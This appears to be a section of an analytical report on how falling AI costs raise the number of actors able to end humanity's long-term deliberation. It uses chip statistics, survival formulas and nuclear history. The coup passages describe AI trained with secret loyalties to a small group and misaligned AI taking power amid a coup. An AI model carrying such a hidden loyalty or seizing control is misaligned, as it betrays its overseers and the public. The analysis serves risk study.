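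This protection has limits. The leader can learn from everything others publish while publishing nothing itself. If AI progress became very fast, a lead of three months might be decisive, and an open model would arrive too late to help anyone resist. The protection also depends on companies that can stop publishing whenever it no longer suits them.

Renting out access to a closed model spreads its benefits to millions of people without letting them remove its safeguards, but a few companies then decide who may use the model and for what. That control worries supporters of open weights. No arrangement so far gives many actors control over advanced AI without also giving it to potential defectors. Concentrated control is probably a greater risk than defection as long as nobody can build a replicator or an extinction-level weapon. Open weights become much harder to defend once a downloaded model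 is enough to build either.

### What a lag of months means for deliberation

Suppose that in January 2030 a company finishes a model that is good enough for a fixed-threshold act. It keeps the model private for three months and then sells access. If open models are four to ten months behind the models on sale, somebody publishes an equally good one between August 2030 and February 2031. Until then, only a few companies have the capability, and perhaps the states that can compel them or steal from them. Afterwards, anyone with suitable hardware has it. That delay would hardly protect a deliberation period of five years, let alone one of centuries.

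The lag for such a capability might be longer than estimated, because the estimates come mostly from short tasks. In AISI's tests, the lag was longer for the long attack than for the short ones, and building a probe would be a far longer project than either. Developers could also stop publishing advanced models because of a law or a loss of income. Small actors would then have to train their own model or steal one, and the wait could again be years.

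Hardware adds a further delay for the smallest actors. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release, so even individuals don't have to wait long if one copy is enough to lock in values. But if this takes thousands of copies working for months, an actor that downloads the weights also needs the chips to run them.

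## What an actor needs besides a capable model

Besides a good model and the chips to run it, an actor needs electricity and factories or laboratories to make whatever the model designs. Depending on what it plans to do, it may also need soldiers, practical skill, people willing to help and a way to hide the work. AI makes some of these much cheaper and hardly affects others. It can already do much of a programmer's job and may one day replace soldiers, but a new chip factory still takes years to build.

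### Who has the chips

Researchers compare stocks of AI chips by converting them to *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases the conversion on how many simple operations a chip can do per second, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's total at just over 15 million in January.

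Five American companies own most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent what they need from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute the leading developers were using in December 2025:

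| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly two fifths of the world's total. Much of the rest is used to choose advertisements, rank posts or serve cloud customers. Renting chips limits what a developer could do alone, because a cloud company that noticed an attempt to seize power could switch them off. A chip owner without a leading model of its own could still run an open model.

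AI compute is just as concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% elsewhere. If the US government took control of the chips on its territory, it would have far more compute than the rest of the world combined. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

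### How many copies each actor could run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, the best open model in May. A model first processes the whole request at once, which mainly requires arithmetic, and then produces its answer one token at a time, which mainly requires fast memory. The paper estimates how long each stage takes, then corrects for inefficiency using 111 real test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their nominal arithmetic speed and 30% of their nominal memory speed.

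Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of these chips by the end of 2025, with 72 chips in each. For requests of 25,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could together produce 6 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes that a user wants at least 35 tokens per second. If a "copy" means one stream of text at that speed, then

6 billion ÷ 48,000 = 125,000 tokens per second per rack

125,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 3,600 copies per rack, or about 50 per chip

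Other tests give a similar number. Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code and counts how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 on measures of this kind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in December, needs more hardware than K2.6. Moonshot describes it on its product site, Kimi, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it is the same size as K3. The chipmaker AMD says K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.6. A reasonable guess is that a chip can run a third as many copies of K3.1 Pro as of K2.6, or about 17.

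The table applies these rates to three kinds of actor. The firm has as much compute as OpenAI had in December 2025, and each new Nvidia chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The small state spends $1 billion on 20,000 chips, at an assumed $50,000 each including the building. The individual either buys eight chips, about the fewest that can hold K3.1 Pro, or spends $300 a day on rented access. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from K2.6, and some Apple engineers reportedly have a daily allowance of that size.

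| Actor | Copies of Kimi K2.6 | Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm, 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 35 million | 12 million |
| Small state, 20,000 chips | 1 million | 330,000 |
| Individual who owns eight chips ($400,000) | 400 | 130 |
| Individual who rents for $300 a day | 8 | 3 |

A copy does roughly as much work as one person, on tasks it can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A copy that runs day and night produces about 3 million a day, so it replaces between 0.4 and 4 people. The individual who rents has the equivalent of a small team, and the small state has the equivalent of a very large company's workforce in extra workers.

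The same Epoch AI article estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers with the chips it had in 2025. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, so all these numbers are rough.

The numbers of copies are also much lower for long projects. A copy with 128,000 tokens in its context, instead of 25,000, takes up about twelve times as much of a chip's capacity. The small state would then have about 28,000 copies of K3.1 Pro, and the owner of eight chips would have eleven. Designing a weapon or a space probe is probably closer to this case.

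The firm's numbers are also too high because many of its chips are older. Wccftech gives only 1.4 agents per chip for Nvidia's H200, one fortieth of its figure for the GB300, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that chips of the H200's generation struggle to run K3 at all. Counting smuggled chips of that age in H100-equivalents thus overstates how useful they are for the largest models. OpenAI also used only about half its compute to run models in 2025. To reach the numbers in the table, a company would have to stop its research and turn away its customers, which people would notice.

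Copies of any given model are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because the new chips have better memory and connections. But AI also increases competition for chips. Rough indicators from Epoch AI suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says chip production is limiting how fast AI compute can grow.

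Cheaper copies help an actor attempting a fixed-threshold act, but they don't give an actor seeking dominance a larger share of the world's copies.

### Energy, factories and laboratories

Electricity to run a model is a small obstacle for a state. At Wccftech's rate of 61,400 agents per megawatt, the small state's 20,000 chips would draw about 19 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads might double that, to about what 30,000 American homes use. Newer chips also need much less power per agent than the H200, which ran only 2,600 agents per megawatt.

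Physical acts need far more energy. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules a year. At that rate, supplying the energy for one of Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes would take 50 years. AI might help engineers design better power stations, but somebody would still have to build them.

Factories are a harder limit, and chips are the clearest example. CNAS points out that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects this to give Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan bargaining power early in a period of very fast AI progress, because they make essential chips or the machines that produce them. A country with a sudden lead in software would still need their cooperation to get more chips.

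China's experience suggests that having good models isn't enough. China has them, along with plenty of money and engineers, but it hasn't been able to close the gap in computing power quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

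This could change if robots learn to build and run factories. The first such factories would still need ordinary machines, materials and land, so actors that already have industry would start ahead. A biological laboratory costs far less than a chip factory, so lack of equipment is a weaker barrier to a biological attack than to a space probe.

### Practical skill

Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether AI could make up for a lack of these skills. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

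This is better evidence than an exam score, because people had to do the physical work themselves. It suggests that in 2025 a capable model was not enough to enable a novice to carry out a biological attack. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate benefit, and the result doesn't apply to experts, who may be better at using the advice. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so a trial with the models of December 2026 might give a different result.

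AI is further ahead where it can do the experiments itself. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulated human body and taught it to walk. At first the figure collapsed within seconds, but the model studied the failures and changed its approach, and by the end the figure walked for 11.2 seconds without falling. This is easy in a simulation because a failed attempt wastes almost nothing, while each attempt in a laboratory uses up materials and time. AI therefore lowers the cost of skill much more for hacking and design than for work that requires hands, at least until robots are good enough.

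### Force and people willing to help

Seizing power has always required many people. A ruler needs soldiers and officials to arrest opponents, collect taxes or fire on a crowd, and each of them may refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose a plot needs *k* people who each independently agree to join with probability *p*. The chance that all of them agree is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9, that chance is 0.003% for a plot that needs 100 people, 12% for one that needs 20, and 73% for one that needs three. Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers often join the side they expect to win, so large coups sometimes succeed, but any plot is still easier if it needs fewer people.

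AI could reduce that number almost to zero. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use it for a coup, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

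A leader could replace staff with AI loyal only to that leader. A president might start with analysts and administrators, which would look like ordinary cost-cutting, and later automate parts of the police and army. A general who used to need the obedience of thousands of soldiers would then only need to control the instructions their replacements follow.

The second is secret loyalty. Someone who helps train a model could make it favour a small group while it appears to serve everyone. If a government then used that model throughout its offices and weapons, the group would have agents in all of them without recruiting anyone. A human spy network becomes easier to discover as it grows, because each new member might talk. Extra copies of a model add no human witnesses, but one inspection that found the loyalty would expose every copy.

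The third is exclusive access. A few people might have far better AI than anyone else, for example because their company had not yet released it. They could use it to plan the coup, find weaknesses in military computers or design weapons, while their opponents had only the older models.

AI does less to reduce the cost of force. It can fly drones and break into computers, but weapons still come from factories, and armies have most of the weapons. A company without an army would have to build weapons unnoticed, take over someone else's, or get a government to hand over control. A head of state already commands an army and mainly needs it to obey.

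### More groups inside the same organisations

Automation can therefore increase the number of able actors without adding any organisations. Suppose there are five leading AI developers, each with ten people who have enough access to give a model a secret loyalty. If a plot needs the whole leadership of a company, there are at most five possible plots. If any three of the ten people are enough, there are 120 possible groups at each company and 600 in total. If one person is enough, there are 50 possible plotters, each of whom can act without persuading anyone else.

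The 600 groups overlap heavily, so they are not 600 independent dangers. But counting only companies would give five in every case and would not show that a plot no longer needed anyone's agreement.

Developers and governments can reduce the number of such groups by requiring more people to agree. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to the models, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give anyone control of the whole army. These measures work only if the people who would gain from removing them can't do so alone.

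Plotters who replace people with AI also take a risk, because they have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, since the plotters couldn't easily use humans to keep it under control. This might deter careful plotters, but if they went ahead, deliberation would end whether they or their AI won.

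In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts considered the centralisation of power one of the five most severe. On average, they gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. However, the study counted anything from a $100 billion loss to worldwide authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence of how likely lock-in is.

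### Secrecy

For a fixed-threshold act, secrecy may matter as much as chips, and it is easiest for the smallest actors. Eight chips draw perhaps 15 kilowatts including cooling, which a small workshop could supply, and nobody can tell from outside what they are running. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is harder to hide because it is a large building with its own power lines. MacAskill thinks a country that sharply accelerated its AI development would find it very hard to keep this from a rival, because spies and hackers are so good.

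Chip smuggling falls between these cases. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the trade. Investigators can thus detect large secret purchases afterwards from mismatched records, but they identify few individual shipments.

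AI can make secrecy both easier and harder to keep. A group that needs three people instead of three thousand has fewer potential informers. But AI can also search customs records, satellite images and messages for signs of preparation, and governments have more of this data than anyone else. AI probably helps small groups inside powerful organisations most, because they can hide unusual work among millions of legitimate tasks.

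### What each actor could do at the end of 2026

No actor currently seems able to lock in values for the whole world. Nobody can build a self-replicating probe, AI can't yet staff a government or an army, and neither the United States nor China could safely overpower the other. A nuclear war could interrupt deliberation, but it would probably leave survivors who could resume it. The table shows which actors are closest to being able to lock in values and what still prevents each from doing so. Its entries are judgements, and a few could change quickly if AI became reliable enough to replace officials and soldiers.

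| Actor | Has now | Lacks | Acts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Armies, energy, industry, laboratories, large stocks of chips | AI that can replace soldiers and officials, a replicator, the strength to overpower each other | Dominance at home, but only with human helpers; no global act |
| Other states | Police and armies, energy, laboratories; many can afford thousands of chips | Mostly chip factories and launch capacity; AI that can replace soldiers and officials | Dominance at home, but only with human helpers; no global act |
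| Leading AI and cloud companies | The best models, most of the chips, skilled staff; SpaceX also has rockets | Armed force, legal authority, a replicator | None yet; likely to be among the first able to attempt a fixed-threshold act |
| Groups inside states and companies | Access to their organisation's resources, cover for secret work | Enough helpers, or AI that is capable and loyal enough to replace them | An ordinary coup in some states; an AI-enabled one only with more capable AI |
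| Independent groups | Open models, rented chips, secrecy | Industry, armed force, usually laboratory skill | Cyberattacks and other local harm, but no lock-in |
| Individuals | Open models, a few copies, secrecy | Nearly everything else | None, except from a position of power inside an organisation |

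## From the number able to defect to the chance that one does

A deliberation period survives a year only if every able actor either holds back or fails. Suppose there are N able actors, and each has the same independent chance p of ending the deliberation in a given year. A particular actor leaves it intact with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Over T years,

P(deliberation survives) = (1 − p)^(NT)

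*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to destroy it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(N × p) years.

| Able actors | Chance of a defection within a year if p = 1% | Median survival if p = 1% | Highest p that keeps the risk over a century under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
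| 5 | 4.9% | 14 years | about 0.02% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 17 months | about 0.002% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50 days | about 0.0002% |

The chance that at least one actor defects depends only on the number of actors (N) multiplied by the length of time (T), so 500 actors over one century are as likely to produce a defection as five actors over 10,000 years. A deliberation as long as MacAskill's 10,000 years therefore requires extremely reliable actors, even if there are only a handful.

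The chance p depends on both whether an actor tries and whether it succeeds. If each of 500 actors makes an attempt in 1% of years, they will make about 500 attempts in a century. To keep the total risk under 10%, the others would have to stop all but about one attempt in 4,700.

Falling costs make N grow, and Sotos has a formula for that too. If the median is m years with a constant number of actors, and the number actually grows at a continuous rate r, the median becomes

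ln(1 + rm) / r

With 20 able actors and a p of 0.01%, the median, m, is about 350 years. If the number of able actors instead doubles every year, close to the slower of the two growth patterns in the earlier example of actors able to pay, m is only eight years. Making every actor ten times less likely to defect would extend m to just over eleven years, so greater trustworthiness adds very little time when the number of actors is growing this fast.

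For biotechnology, Sotos tried to estimate how large N could get. Over eight years, more than 1.5 million people wrote papers on genetic techniques listed in PubMed, a database of medical research, and about 180,000 of them wrote five or more. Hardly any of these people could end a civilisation today, so N is currently far smaller than either figure. But if new methods gave 10,000 of them that ability, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it per year, the cumulative risk would reach 1% after about ten years.

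### Actors who differ

Real actors differ in p. Sotos points out that, for a given average p, these differences make survival less likely, and concludes that the simple formula gives the best case. If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of defecting in a year, there is a 37% chance that none does. If one is certain to defect that year and the other 99 never would, the average is still 1%, but the deliberation ends within the year.

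Uncertainty about a p that all actors share has the opposite effect. If there are five actors and p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the average is again 1%, which in the simple formula gives a 0.7% chance of surviving a century. The true chance is 50%, because in half the cases nobody would ever defect. Sotos's best case is therefore the best case only if the average is known. Putting a rough guess for p into the formula may give a survival chance that is much too low.

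Falling costs also change which actors are able to defect. If five actors each have a 0.1% chance of defecting in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one does is 0.5%. Adding 495 newcomers who are each a hundredth as likely to defect as the original five only doubles that risk, to 1%, but it rises to 99.3% if the newcomers are ten times as likely to defect.

Newcomers of both kinds seem likely. A company that downloads a powerful open model to do its accounts may gain many abilities it has no interest in using. Most newcomers are probably like this. But a few people will acquire the means because they want to use it, and Sotos notes that p for such a person is close to 1. Almost none of these people can get the means while it costs billions. As the price falls, the total risk could therefore rise sharply even if the average newcomer is harmless.

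### Actors who mean well

An actor can end a deliberation by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and can take some step alone. If the step is harmful, the harm happens even if only one member overestimates its value and takes it. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

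In their model, the step has a true value V, and each of N agents sees V plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the chance that a particular agent gets this wrong is 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one agent acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

The survival formula has the same structure, but it deals with error instead of malice. The table assumes normally distributed errors and measures V in standard deviations of the error, so a step with V = −3 is bad enough that a single agent would almost never misjudge it.

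| Agents | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 49.1% |

These are the chances for a single decision. If new arguments or new AI advice lead the agents to reconsider every few years, each new decision brings another chance of error.

Bostrom and his co-authors give two real examples. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In the second example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large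 areas of farmland.

A careful agent can correct for the curse by asking, before it acts, how good the step is likely to be if everyone else who could take it has considered it and declined. In one of the paper's examples, where good and bad steps are equally common, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Agents can also vote or defer to an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the next year. The paper proposes a general "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse.

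The correction is less useful for lock-in than for the rabbit case. In the model, all the agents are trying to estimate one true value, but actors deliberating about values may disagree about what would count as a good result. If a religious movement that wants to fix its doctrine forever thinks it knows why atheists are wrong, their disagreement gives it no reason to lower its confidence.

The errors may not be independent either. If all the actors consult the same few AI models, they may make the same mistakes. Twenty actors with identical errors are no more likely to act than one, so the chance that at least one acts when V = −1 would fall from 96.8% to 15.9%. However, nobody would then be able to notice the mistake.

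The curse also applies in reverse, when any one agent can block something good. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council are the paper's main example. If a deliberation could end only with everyone's consent, adding participants would make it more likely that someone wrongly refused. Requiring unanimity to protect a deliberation period could therefore cause the endless discussion that Hanson fears.

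The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg largely concede the point. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if the decision had depended on a vote among people with the same security clearance. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent.

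The record is a good reason not to apply the principle of conformity to everything, but it is much weaker evidence about lock-in. After Ellsberg's leak, Americans could still argue about whether it had been right and change their policies again. Dissent has been so valuable partly because people could then keep what worked and drop what didn't, which a successful lock-in would prevent.

### The apocalyptic residual

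Some people would cause a catastrophe on purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

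Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies or global economic output falls by at least half for more than ten years. Bostrom doesn't argue that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

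The best-known illustration is "easy nukes", in which Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. With easy nukes, no single person could have destroyed civilisation, because carrying bombs to hundreds of cities is difficult, but hundreds of people might each have destroyed one city.

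The danger depends on how many successful attacks it takes to destroy civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to make one crude nuclear device. Civilisation would probably be gone within a few years if the same team could instead make a biological weapon that kills billions from a single release. The survival formula describes this second case, where one successful attack is enough.

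Bostrom is pessimistic about shrinking the residual. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind dying. Halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, not 50%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. This assumes that the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anything from one to thousands or more, with each power of ten about equally likely. Halving the residual is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, which removes 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and 5% if it spans six.

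The survival formula gives a similar result when there are many actors. With 500 actors, reducing each one's yearly chance of defecting (p) from 1% to 0.5% lowers the yearly risk that at least one defects only from 99.3% to 91.8%. With five actors, the same change nearly halves that risk, from 4.9% to 2.5%.

The apocalyptic residual matters most for acts that cause extinction, but a deliberation period can also be ended by people who have no wish to destroy anything. Someone might launch a self-replicating probe because they believe that humanity has a duty to settle the stars and that the philosophers have had long enough. Many respectable people share that outlook, so the number willing to end deliberation in this way could easily be far larger than the number willing to end civilisation.

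### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

Able actors also differ in how likely they are to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, and the attacker has to complete every one. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power, following an S-shaped curve. In the model, power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

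They find that if an attack happens, the attacker is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who can succeed.

A simplified version with two kinds of actor shows why the number of steps matters so much. Let there be 10,000 weak actors, who complete each step 10% of the time, and ten strong ones, who complete it 90% of the time. If all of them tried once, the expected numbers of successes would be:

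| Steps | 10,000 weak actors | 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 3.5 |

The weak actors outnumber the strong ones a thousand to one, but this lead shrinks by a factor of nine at every step, so the strong actors are ahead from the fourth step on.

AI could change this by helping with each step. If it raised the weak actors' chance of completing each step from 10% to 50%, their expected number of successes at a five-step project would rise from 0.1 to 312, while the strong actors' could rise from 5.9 to at most 10. Besides adding new actors, cheaper technology can therefore turn many people who were already trying, or would have liked to, into serious threats.

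One difficult step can cancel most of that. If the weak actors have a 50% chance at four of the five steps but only one in a million at the fifth, the expected number of successes falls below 0.001. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that global biological attacks have one step far harder than the rest, so only actors with great resources could succeed. For a space probe, building the replicator is probably such a step. An actor who can buy or copy a finished replicator skips that step, so the protection may last only until somebody builds the first one.

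Governments can use the model to decide where to look, but not to estimate how likely an attack is, because it assumes that actors intend to attack. Strong actors usually have more to lose, so they may be less likely to try. If they are a thousand times less likely to try than weak actors, they are no longer the main danger in a five-step project, because the expected number of successes is 0.006 for strong actors and 0.1 for weak ones.

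### When actors watch each other

The formula treats each actor's decision as independent, but actors react to one another, which can make a deliberation much less stable than the formula implies. Suppose all the actors would rather deliberate, but each would act first if it thought there was more than a 10% chance of someone else acting within the year. Each also has a 0.1% chance per year of defecting for its own reasons. With five actors, each faces a 0.4% chance that another will act first, so they all wait. With 107 actors, that chance passes 10%, and every actor has a reason to move at once. The formula puts the risk for that year at about 10%, but it would really be close to 100%.

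Real actors have different thresholds and can't calculate the risk this precisely, so the collapse would be less sudden.

Game theory gives another reason to expect less restraint in large groups. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, summarises research on social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all would be better off if nobody did. As the number of players grows, each player's restraint achieves less, while the temptation to defect stays the same. Dasdan argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, because the barriers to entry are lower, compliance is harder to verify, and civilian and military uses are hard to separate. The paper, which is preliminary, also rates AI as orders of magnitude worse than nuclear weapons on an index Dasdan devised, though the size of that gap is less convincing than the reasons given for it.

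Actors may also hold back from defecting during a deliberation because they expect others to punish them. In games that repeat indefinitely, patient players who can see what the others do may keep cooperating, because anyone who cheats loses the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. A successful lock-in leaves no later rounds, so the others have to punish a defector while it is still preparing. This works best against large projects, which are hard to hide.

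### More contenders for dominance

Adding actors affects dominance acts differently, because each contender lowers the others' chance of success. Suppose that an attempt to seize world power succeeds with a probability equal to the actor's share of all the contenders' strength, and that every contender makes an attempt in 1% of years. Five equal contenders each have a 20% chance of success, so the total risk is 5 × 1% × 20% = 1% a year. With 500 equal contenders, it is 500 × 1% × 0.2%, which is also 1%. The number of contenders doesn't change the total risk because their shares always add up to one.

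If the winner has to be stronger than all the others combined, extra contenders make an attempt less likely to succeed, and the danger could be greatest when there are only one or two.

More contenders mean more failed attempts. In the example, five contenders make a failed attempt about once in 25 years, and 500 make about five a year. Any of these attempts could turn into a major war, which might destroy the institutions that deliberation depends on even if nobody won.

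How often strong actors make an attempt depends on what they expect to gain. Bostrom contrasts easy nukes with a "safe first strike", where only a few states have the weapons but whoever attacks first survives. American war plans leaned much more towards pre-emptive attack before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers became able to retaliate after being hit. Missile submarines helped make retaliation possible because neither side could expect to find them all. If a new technology made submarines easy to track, two actors might be more dangerous than a hundred who expect retaliation, even if the two actors' values hadn't changed.

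### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the best available test of how many actors with a dangerous ability use it. In March 1963, President Kennedy told a news conference that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There are nine nuclear powers today, the same number Bostrom counted in 2019.

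Many other states had the means to build nuclear weapons, though there is no agreed count, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began weapons programmes and gave them up. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Germany and Japan have had the necessary industry for decades. R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation, argued in 2014 that even gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for most modern programmes, are within reach of many states, so export controls alone can't explain why so few have bombs.

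Many more states were able to build nuclear weapons than were willing to. Bostrom attributes the low number of willing states partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Many states also had allies who promised to defend them, and expected that building a bomb would bring sanctions or lead their neighbours to build one too. Restraint only required most governments to conclude that they were better off without the weapon.

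This is encouraging, but a deliberation period needs far more restraint. Five more states have the weapons today than in 1963. If about 20 others were able to build them throughout those 63 years, the rate was five in 1,260 state-years, or about 0.4% a year. With 20 able actors and a yearly chance of defection (p) of 0.4% for each, the chance of getting through a century without a defection is about 0.03%. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a success by the standards of arms control. But if one more state building a bomb had been enough to end humanity's deliberation, it would have ended in October 1964, when China tested its first one, 19 months after Kennedy spoke.

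Building a weapon is much less drastic than using it, so the record of use may be the fairer comparison. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the nine nuclear states have had them for about 500 state-years in total. If the chance of use had been 0.6% per state-year, there would have been only a 5% chance of getting through that period without nuclear war, so a higher rate is unlikely. But to keep the total risk from five actors under 10% over a century, each would need a rate of about 0.02% per year. The record is compatible with that rate, and also with one nearly thirty times higher. Historians who have studied the Cold War's false alarms and crises disagree about how much luck helped to prevent nuclear war.

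### Why small groups may behave differently

Only states are known to have had nuclear weapons. Small groups have never been able to make one, so this is not evidence of their restraint. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two such groups in a few decades is a small number, but a deliberation period fails if even one succeeds.

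Besides needing many people's cooperation, a government has cities that others can retaliate against and trade that they can cut off. A group of ten people who already agree with each other has none of these restraints. There are also only about 200 states, which would limit N even if all of them became able actors, while the number of possible small groups has no comparable limit.

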